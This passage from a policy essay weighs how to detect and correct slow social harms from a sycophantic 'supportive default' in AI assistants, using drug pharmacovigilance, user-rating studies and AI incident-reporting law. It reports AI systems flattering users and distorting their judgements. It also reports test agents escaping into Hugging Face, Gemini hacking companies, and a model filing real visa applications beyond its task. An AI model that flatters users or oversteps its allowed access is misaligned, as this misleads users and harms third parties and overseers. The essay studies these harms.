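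In one dimension, the position might be the weight that someone gives to staying on good terms with relatives. The best weight may rise slowly as parents age and siblings have to share their care. Let *V* be the user's value, *M* the assistant's model of it and *E* the best value for the circumstances. Leaving out random exploration and any net pull from other people, the rules for each time step are:

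change in *V* = *a*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *l*(*V* − *M*)

Here *w* is how fast the user learns from experience, *a* is how strongly the assistant influences the user, and *l* is how fast the assistant updates its model. Since *M* reflects the past, the assistant pulls the user towards values they used to hold.

Now let *E* drift at a steady speed *v*. After a while, all three positions move at that speed and the distances between them stop changing. The assistant moves by *v* each step only if *l*(*V* − *M*) = *v*, so it trails the user by *v*/*l*. Putting this into the rule for the user gives *w*(*E* − *V*) − *av*/*l* = *v*, and the user's lag behind circumstances is

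*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*l*).

This agrees with the solution Tomašev and colleagues derive for a single user. With *v* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1, *a* = 0.2 and *l* = 0.05, the lag is 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5, compared with 0.1 without the assistant's influence.

People might be expected to abandon an assistant that holds them back this much. In the model they don't, because the chance that they use it depends only on how closely it agrees with them:

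chance of use = exp(−*g*(*V* − *M*)²).

The constant *g* is the user's sensitivity to disagreement, which the researchers normally set at 5. The table shows what happens as the assistant's influence increases.

| | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's lag behind circumstances | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Assistant's lag behind circumstances | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Gap between user and assistant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
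| Chance of use | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The user falls further behind, but the assistant falls behind at the same rate, so the gap between them stays the same. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The problem would not show up in usage figures. In one simulation, strongly influenced users were stuck with outdated values after a sudden, large change in circumstances, but they kept using their assistants heavily throughout. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding part of the disagreement. If it hides half of the squared gap in this example, the chance of use rises to 90%.

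In an extension of the model, institutions gradually adapt to the values people hold, so *E* moves towards *V*. If they adapt at a rate of 0.1, the drift in the example slows to a sixth of its original speed and the user's lag shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.08. An investigator who measured only the lag would mistake the slower movement of the standard of comparison for a great improvement.

These results follow from the model's rules and aren't evidence about real people, from whom nobody estimated *a*, *w* or *l*. The model also fits the supportive default imperfectly. An assistant that mirrors its user instantly (*l* = 1) adds almost nothing to the lag, which would be 0.12. Constant affirmation is more likely to do harm by stopping the user from learning from the sister's reactions, which would lower *w*. Halving *w* doubles the lag, again without widening the gap between user and assistant.

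The most important assumption here is that *E* is the right place to be. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish adaptive change from harmful change. If society were drifting towards weaker protection of human rights, an assistant that held people to their old values would help them.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

Real conversations give some evidence of how people judge an assistant that influences them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A Claude model graded each conversation, and Clio grouped similar ones.

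Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8% of conversations about relationships or lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind. One group of conversations showed an extreme version of the supportive default. Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", declared the users' feelings valid and told them to leave. The users kept asking whether they were wrong, and accepted Claude's verdicts without reasoning independently.

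Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Ratings fell below average if users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude drafted and then regretting it. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. Ratings stayed above average if users had adopted a false belief, and most of these users went on believing it.

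The regretful users are evidence against the strongest version of the changing-standards argument, because they noticed the harm and said so. But the researchers identified such cases partly by looking for regret, so the low ratings are not surprising. In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had become distorted. They warn against taking comfort from this, since they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. The method would therefore miss a user whose standards had changed so completely that they saw no harm.

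The ratings have other weaknesses. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more balanced reply, and some may have knowingly wanted someone else to decide. The study shows that approval and risk can occur together, but not that the conversations changed what users approve of.

Training might not correct the problem either. Developers often train assistants using a preference model, which predicts the replies people will favour. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest neither reduced the share of disempowering ones nor raised it substantially.

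### Holding on to the earlier standard

One remedy is to decide what would count as harm before anybody adopts the norm. Großmann argues that AI systems should face targets fixed in advance, because almost any bad result can otherwise be relabelled as "unintended" later. He compares this to negligence law, in which courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time. Fixing targets in advance would also stop developers from relabelling a bad result as harmless. Before releasing the supportive default, a developer could publish a list of outcomes that would count against it, such as a fall in the share of users who have spoken to each of their siblings in the past month.

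Counts of behaviour suit this purpose better than ratings. A woman who rates her relationship with her sister five out of seven every year may be lowering her expectations as the relationship declines. Researchers can check for this by asking people to rate the same written case each year, such as one about two sisters who speak only at Christmas. If the average rating for that case rises from two to four among users of the supportive assistant but stays at two in a neutral holdout group, the norm has changed the users' standard. This comparison would directly test whether the norm changes people's standards, which is the step in the argument that nobody has yet demonstrated.

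A list of harms made in advance covers only those its writers can imagine. A list for DES made in 1947 would have included miscarriage, but probably not cancer twenty years later in the daughters of women who took the drug.

Another remedy is to use judges whom the norm has not reached. Members of the holdout group could read accounts of quarrels from both groups, without knowing which assistant each person had used, and judge how well each person had behaved. They would be better judges than people who avoid AI by choice, who probably differ from users in many other ways. But members of the holdout group have friends who use the supportive assistant, and if Qiu and colleagues are right about feedback between models and culture, they will eventually absorb some of the norm from what they read and hear. Researchers should therefore collect some judgements before release and keep them for comparison.

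Outside researchers can help by reducing the company's control over which questions are studied. Anthropic, for example, has piloted a programme in which three external institutions designed and ran their own studies of Claude usage data. But these researchers may well discuss their own quarrels with Claude, so we can't treat them as unexposed to its norms.

Costello and colleagues found that a correction reversed the beliefs that the AI had promoted, which suggests that exposed people could still serve as judges. Researchers could show users the other side of the story and then ask them again. If a user still approves of the assistant's advice after reading her sister's account, her answer is more informative than a thumbs up given without it.

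Researchers could also measure only outcomes that people with very different moral views regard as bad, such as violence and suicide. Estrangement in general does not qualify, because some people see cutting off a relative as a failure of duty and others see it as a right. An estrangement that both relatives regret would come close. Such measures are hard to dispute, but they leave out cases in which a norm has changed how someone judges the outcome, since a person who has stopped caring about a relationship will not regret losing it.

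A committee could choose the measures through a fair procedure instead of seeking unanimity. Großmann considers a similar proposal, that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process, and finds it more plausible than assuming one correct set of values. The difficulty is then deciding which process is fair.

### Moral progress as a false alarm

These remedies all protect the earlier standard, which may have been wrong. Some users have relatives who beat or exploit them, and an assistant that sides with these users may help them leave. A monitor that counts every lost relationship as a harm would count these departures as harms too.

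The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. Nearly every past society did so, and many of the people responsible believed they were behaving well. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised for having abolished human sacrifice, while they kept slaves and crucified people.

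Williams adds an argument from probability. A society can go badly wrong about animals, prisons, poverty, future generations and much else. Suppose somebody is 95% confident of being right on each of 15 independent questions of this kind. The chance of being right on all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so at least one serious mistake is more likely than not. Williams regards these figures as conservative, because the real list is longer and some of the probabilities of error are higher. The questions may be less independent than the calculation assumes, since people who reason badly about one may reason badly about others. That would raise the chance of having no mistakes at all, though it would do nothing to weaken the historical argument.

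Ending a wrong can look harmful by the standards of the people who commit it. Williams points out that white Southerners before the American Civil War were correct that abolition would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life. They were wrong to think that these harms could outweigh the importance of ending slavery. A monitoring office that used the slave-owners' list of harms would have recorded real losses after abolition and raised the alarm, but it would not have recorded what slavery did to the enslaved.

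Surveillance can therefore show that values have changed without showing that they have got worse. If the score for the two sisters who speak only at Christmas rises from two to four, researchers have measured a two-point change but have not learned which score is closer to the truth. Williams assumes that there is a truth to find, as moral realists do. Someone who rejects that assumption can still measure how far values have moved from the earlier standard, but needs another reason to call the change a mistake.

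Investigators should not welcome every change just because progress is possible. Williams observes that social changes made at random, without understanding what was wrong before, are as likely to make things worse as better. A default that emerged because users pressed thumbs up is close to random in this sense, because nobody chose it for its moral merits.

How people came to change their minds also matters. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Costello's team found that an AI became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories once the researchers told it to give only accurate information. If a change in values likewise disappears when the assistant has to be accurate, it probably was not progress.

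The supportive default does badly on this test. An assistant that agrees with everybody would also have agreed with the sister if she had asked, so its agreement isn't evidence of who was right. A user who treats it as evidence is mistaken, whatever the correct view of family duty. The user's new view could still be sound, because people sometimes reach good conclusions for bad reasons.

A list of harms drawn up in advance should be open to revision, since the earlier standard may be wrong. Williams gives the example of the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 and the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Williams prefers sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it long enough to judge its effects choose to keep it.

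When a norm changes people's standards, the judgement of those who have lived with it is most in doubt. But users of the supportive default know what it is like to live with, and the holdout group does not. A developer could give both groups the same accounts of what had happened to people's families, then ask them whether to keep the default. If the users voted to keep it and the holdout group voted to drop it, the disagreement would be a finding worth investigating.

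## From a signal to a correction

Once investigators agree that a drug or a norm does harm, somebody has to decide what to do. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists the usual options. Regulators or manufacturers can add a warning to the label, name a group of patients who should not take the drug, write to doctors, or leave the choice to informed patients. In the most serious cases they withdraw the drug. Regulators can also restrict how doctors supply it or order a further study.

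Even a very dangerous drug can stay on sale under restrictions. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests and used contraception.

| Action | Example from medicine | Equivalent for the supportive default |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | Sudden vision loss added to semaglutide's product information | A notice that the assistant has heard only one side of the quarrel |
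| Restrict use | Thalidomide only with pregnancy tests and contraception | No automatic support for under-18s, or after ten conversations about the same person |
| Require a study | Follow-up trials after accelerated approval | A holdout group that keeps a neutral assistant |
| Withdraw | Rofecoxib in 2004 | A neutral assistant for everyone |

A notice is easy to add, but it may not help much. In experiments by Cheng's team, a flattering reply had much the same effect whether or not readers thought a human had written it, so reminding users that they are talking to an AI would probably not protect them. Restrictions look more promising for norms than for drugs, because doctors can prescribe a drug to patients outside the approved group, whereas a developer controls every reply its assistant gives.

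### 462 withdrawn medicines

Onakpoya's team, which also wrote the review of anti-obesity drugs, searched for every prescription medicine that a regulator or company had withdrawn since 1950 because of adverse reactions. For each one, they recorded the dates of the launch, the first published report of the reaction, and the first withdrawal anywhere. The table gives the median intervals between these dates, with the range for the middle half of the products in brackets.

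| Interval | All 462 products | 286 products launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

The first two rows don't add up to the third because medians, unlike averages, need not add up.

Reports of harm have come sooner for newer drugs, but withdrawals have not consistently followed faster. Among products launched after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found no steady fall in the time between the first report and withdrawal. Drugs whose harms were reported early were not withdrawn any sooner after the first report than other drugs. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of establishing causes and to inconsistent decisions by regulators. They did find some improvement since the 1960s. From 1985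 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over 50% for all 462 products.

Part of the apparent gain in speed comes from how the list was made. The search ended in 2014, so the list leaves out slow withdrawals of recent drugs. A drug launched in 2004 could appear only if it was withdrawn within ten years, while a drug launched in 1954 had sixty.

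The evidence behind these decisions was mostly weak. Case reports were the best available evidence for 330 of the 462 products, or 71%. Randomised trials supported 27 withdrawals and systematic reviews only 6. The share based on case reports fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 64% for those from the 1990s, and to 35% (9 of 26) for those launched between 2000 and 2008. The case-report category also covers case-control studies, which the grading scale puts on the same level.

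Case reports can be persuasive when the injury is distinctive or dramatic. Liver damage led to 81 withdrawals, more than any other reaction, and deaths contributed to 114. When patients' livers are failing, a regulator who waits for a randomised trial will probably act too late. The supportive default would produce no such injuries, so evidence of harm would have to come from comparisons between groups. Such comparisons supported only a small minority of drug withdrawals.

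Countries also reached different decisions. Only 43 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179, or 39%, were withdrawn in just one country. Withdrawals were rarer in Africa, where many regulators lack the staff and systems to monitor drugs. Some of these differences may not reflect disagreement, because a drug can only be withdrawn where it is sold, and Onakpoya's team did not know where each product had been on sale.

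For gradual adoption of a norm to be safe, then, the harm has to appear, investigators have to confirm it, and somebody has to act, all while people can still undo the change. With *R* for the time between confirmation and action, the earlier condition becomes

*L* + *D* + *R* < *W*.

For drugs launched after 1960, the median for the whole left-hand side was ten years. A developer that revised its assistant every six months would release 20 versions in that time.

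### European reporting rules

Several laws now tell AI developers to report harm. Articles 55, 72 and 73 of the European Union's AI Act matter most here.

Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including the models behind the leading assistants. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that these developers must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

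The other two articles cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Article 72 is the closest equivalent to pharmacovigilance in AI law, because it requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the deadline ranges from two to fifteen days, depending on the incident's type and severity.

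It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 take practical effect. The online copy of *Article 73* at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. But according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay concerns sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which define which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so they may already apply formally, but they have little to apply to until the definitions take effect.

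### American reporting rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta say that both shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident.

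No federal statute clearly requires such reports, though the White House began to demand them in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces this demand to a disclosure by Anthropic. The company reported that a model under test had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In all, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

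A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told AI companies to disclose and remedy such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

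In October the task force warned that it would not tolerate late notification, but on 12 November its officials urged other agencies to limit enforcement over security incidents for at least 12 months, because fear of punishment could discourage companies from sharing information. This account comes from one anonymous official cited in JRJ's *White House calls for relaxing accountability* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

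### Would a slow social harm count?

If a developer had good evidence that its popular assistant had slightly weakened a million friendships by being supportive by default, none of the current rules would clearly require a report.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Would the weakened friendships count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 55 and 73 | An incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not, unless somebody became seriously ill |
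| California, SB 53 | Mainly catastrophic harm, or stolen model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury | No |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same as California | No |
| Federal guidance (voluntary) | Significant actions by an AI agent that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls | No |

California's law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a million small losses spread over five years would not qualify. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the federal definition of an incident and also covers near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. The supportive default would be neither an incident nor a near-miss under that definition, because an assistant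 that follows it does what its developer trained it to do and leaves every control intact.

The European wording is slightly broader. An incident counts if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed outcomes, and a lost relationship can contribute to serious depression. But depression is common, so the developer could rarely tell whether the default had caused a particular case. The European Commission says Article 73 aims to detect risks early, yet every outcome on the list is a harm that has already occurred.

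A different part of Article 55 may be more useful. Besides reporting incidents, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include foreseeable negative effects on society that can spread at scale. A gradual loss of people's ability to make up after a quarrel could fit that description. But the Act also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and this one may not be, because a small, cheap model can just as readily produce replies that favor the user's side.

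Legislators wrote the EU AI Act's literal definition of "serious incident" with AI systems in mind, rather than the general-purpose models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that lawyers should interpret the term by its purpose, which includes helping to identify systemic risks and giving governments information that only the companies hold. Under that interpretation, an incident report could be one way to learn about broad social effects, although it would still have to start with an incident.

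These rules clearly don't cover a cooling friendship, since they may not cover even far more dramatic events. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said that the incident did not reach the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but Fischer and Presta say it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at all.

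### Independent investigation

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anybody reports incidents, investigates them independently or uses the lessons across the industry. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and published its own report. GovAI says that these voluntary efforts produced useful lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. The EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with competitors.

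Other cases support the complaint that too much depends on the companies. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

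GovAI recommends covering near-misses and incidents during training and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they carried out the plans. GovAI also wants better ways to trace an action to the agent responsible, and a trial of "safe harbour" arrangements to protect companies that report early and candidly.

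Most of these proposals are designed for an event on a particular date, but two would help with slow harms. If a developer had to preserve old models and records of exposure for ten years, investigators could reconstruct what users had experienced before a relationship failed. And if independent researchers had to analyse the data from a holdout group, the developer could not quietly drop an unwelcome result.

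Government investigators need independence too. The obvious American candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the government's AI testing centre. The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which raised concerns about the centre's independence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and an agency without regulatory powers as a main design decision. A company may speak more freely to an agency that cannot fine it, but such an agency also cannot order a correction.

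### The case for narrow thresholds

Lawmakers would probably be wrong to close these gaps by widening the definition of an incident until it covers the supportive default. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the problem with corporate cybersecurity. A company that defines an attack too narrowly misses real attacks, while one that defines it too widely creates needless work for its security staff. A complicated definition also slows the response, because staff must work out whether an event qualifies while the attack continues.

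The volume of reports alone would make a wide definition of "incident" unworkable for AI. If 100 million users each had one conversation a month in which an assistant took their side, and every such conversation counted as an incident, developers would file 1.2 billion reports a year, about 200 times as many as the FDA was processing for all the products it regulates.

Wider duties can also make companies less candid. Hoefer points out that a good incident report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law gives some companies and others a reason to avoid reporting. If a harm is slow to appear, a developer can avoid having to report it, without concealing anything, by not running the long study that would reveal it.

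Drug regulators deal with urgent and gradual harms separately. An American drug company must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days, while other reactions can wait for a periodic report on the drug as a whole. AI reporting laws have mostly copied the first duty. A narrow incident rule could remain if developers also had to publish, perhaps once a year, their assistants' main defaults, how many people had encountered them, and how those people compared with a holdout group.

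Matias and Zhang raise another problem for either kind of report. New York identifies the models it regulates by how much money and computing power were used to train them. Developers also cannot observe how people use openly released models, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to everyone who helps deploy a system. For the supportive default, this could include a company that builds a companionship app on somebody else's model and instructs the model to always take the user's side.

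### What a rollback leaves behind

Software is much easier to withdraw than a drug. OpenAI took about 24 hours to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, whereas a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients' homes. A rollback ends people's exposure to the norm, but they keep the habits they learned from it.

In the earlier example, the default's effect on the share of users who make up after a quarrel grows steadily to 15 points over five years. Suppose the developer then removes the default, and the effect halves every two years as people relearn what they had lost. One way to measure the total damage is to multiply the size of the effect by how long it lasts. Before the rollback, the damage is

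½ × 5 × 15 = 37.5 point-years.

After the rollback, it is

15 × 2/ln 2 ≈ 43 point-years.

More than half of the damage would come after the correction. If people recovered faster, with the effect halving every six months, the later damage would be only about 11 point-years. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because studies of AI users have not followed people long enough after a norm ended.

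Institutions recover more slowly, because somebody has to reopen the decision. A school board that adopted a discipline code after consulting an assistant will keep the code when the developer changes the model. Teachers will have trained under it, and parents may have chosen the school because of it. The board would need a reason to vote again, and it may never learn that the advice behind the code has changed.

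Users can also switch to another assistant that still has the norm. Patients can likewise get a drug from abroad if only one country withdraws it, but they usually have to travel or find an illegal supplier, while a user can switch assistants in a minute. If one developer withdraws a norm, the users most attached to it may therefore move to a competitor, leaving their total exposure much the same.

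### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It also announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, and said its tests showed no resulting rise in sycophancy. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that share may have been hundreds of thousands of people.

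People may have protested for reasons other than losing the supportive default, since GPT-4o had a distinctive style, people had built working habits around it, and OpenAI had removed it without warning. Still, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter less, so the episode is the closest example so far of withdrawing such a norm. Length of exposure may also have mattered. Users were glad when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update of April 2025, but that update had lasted only days, while GPT-4o had been available for 15 months.

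A regulator would find the protests hard to interpret, because patients who object to losing a drug that helps them sound much like patients who object because they depend on it. The regulator could try to tell which it is by asking the protesters again some months later. If people who said they had lost a friend now see more of their other friends and don't want the old model back, dependence is the better explanation. If they are lonelier than before, the model was probably helping them.

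Doctors often reduce a dose gradually when a patient's body has adapted to a drug. A developer could likewise announce the end of the supportive default in advance and phase it out over several months, starting with new users, who haven't become used to it. This would prolong exposure for the heaviest users, so it makes sense only when the harm builds up slowly.

### False alarms

A correction can also be a mistake. Onakpoya and colleagues note that withdrawing a drug can deprive patients of an effective treatment and undermine public confidence in medicines, and that withdrawals are contentious when no concrete evidence links the drug to the harm. Their data do not show how many of the 462 withdrawals were justified.

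The scare over Bendectin, an American pill for morning sickness, is a well-documented false alarm. The manufacturer stopped selling the drug in 1983 after plaintiffs claimed in lawsuits that it caused birth defects, although research had not supported the claim. Birth defects did not become rarer afterwards, but more pregnant women went into hospital with severe vomiting. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. The hormone warnings also took more than two decades to revise.

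The women with severe vomiting at least appeared in hospital records. The supportive default may help some users leave a violent partner or stop blaming themselves for a parent's cruelty. If a developer removed it by mistake, these users would have no reason to report anything, because they would not know what the assistant would otherwise have told them.

False alarms would be common if developers tested many norms. Suppose that 10 out of 100 norms are harmful, and that a study of each norm detects a harmful one 80% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5% of the time. On average, the studies would flag 8 harmful norms and 4.5 harmless ones, so 36% of the alarms would be false. If regulators acted only after a second, independent study flagged the same norm, about 1 alarm in 30 would be false. But they would then miss an average of 3.6 of the 10 harmful norms instead of 2, and every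 correction would take longer.

How sure a regulator should be before withdrawing a norm depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the norm is harmful, *H* the harm that withdrawal would prevent if it is, *B* the benefit that people would lose if it is not, and *S* the cost of the change itself, including the distress of attached users. Withdrawal is the better choice when

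*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B* + *S*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*B* + *S*)/(*B* + *H*).

If a norm's possible harm is four times its possible benefit and nobody is attached to it yet, removing it is justified when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 20%. If attachment later makes the disruption from removing it as large as the possible benefit (*S* = *B*), the required probability doubles to 40%. If lasting habits also mean that removal can prevent only half of the original harm, the required probability rises to 67%. The longer people live with a norm, the stronger the evidence needed to remove it, even though the norm is no less harmful.

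Regulators need less evidence for actions that sacrifice little if the alarm is false. Notices to users and restrictions for teenagers are such actions, so a regulator can reasonably introduce one after the first study and wait for the second before withdrawing the norm. Onakpoya's team recommends something similar for drugs, with formal studies soon after the first suspicions and temporary suspensions or restrictions as an option.

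### Review dates and action thresholds

Onakpoya's team also calls for universal guidelines on when to withdraw a drug, because countries have acted inconsistently. A developer could go further and publish its rules for withdrawing a norm before adopting it, when there are no attached users to disappoint. The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is a partial precedent. It advises companies to set criteria and severity scores for incidents beforehand and to write down how they will respond to defined scenarios. The guidance concerns agents that break their operators' controls, but a developer could prepare for slow harms in the same way.

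For the supportive default, the developer might compare a holdout group of 10,000 people with 10,000 who have the default, and schedule reviews after six months, one year, three years and five years. The Bonferroni correction for repeated testing would lower the significance level of each review from 5% to 1.25%. With 80% power, each review could detect a difference of about 2.4 percentage points in the share of people who made up after their last quarrel.

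If the harm grew by a quarter of a point each month, the six-month review would have only about a 35% chance of detecting it, because the difference would be only 1.5 points by then. The one-year review would have a 96% chance. The later reviews should therefore go ahead even if the first finds no harm.

The developer could commit itself to rules such as these, with figures that are only illustrative:

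| Result of a review | Action |
|---|---|
| At least 1 point worse than the neutral group, but not statistically significant | Survey more of the heaviest users |
| Significantly worse, by less than 3 points | Notify users, turn the default off for teenagers and start a second study |
| Significantly worse by 3 points or more, or a second study confirms a smaller harm | Phase out the default for everyone |
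| Five-year review rules out a harm of 2 points or more | Keep the default and end the comparison |
| The developer does not deliver the data on time | Return to the neutral assistant until it does |

Under the last rule, missing data counts against the company that was supposed to collect it. The other rules still leave room for judgement. A norm could pass on this measure while doing harm that nobody thought to measure, so unexpected evidence should be grounds for an earlier review. A review should also consider benefits, such as the number of people who left a violent home, because an average can hide large gains for a few.

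A developer that chose its own thresholds could set them too high for any realistic result to reach. An outside body should therefore approve them before the release, when neither side can tailor them to the results. Changing a threshold later should require a public explanation.

Norms that people spread among themselves have no developer to make such a commitment, but the institutions that adopt them can set their own review dates. A school board could give its discipline code a four-year sunset clause and list the figures on exclusions and bullying that it will examine before renewing the code.

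A developer that withdraws a norm should also set a date to review that decision. After phasing out the supportive default, the developer could randomly assign a few thousand volunteers to keep or lose it, then compare the two groups a year later. If those who kept it were doing better, the developer would find out much sooner than the makers of Bendectin did.
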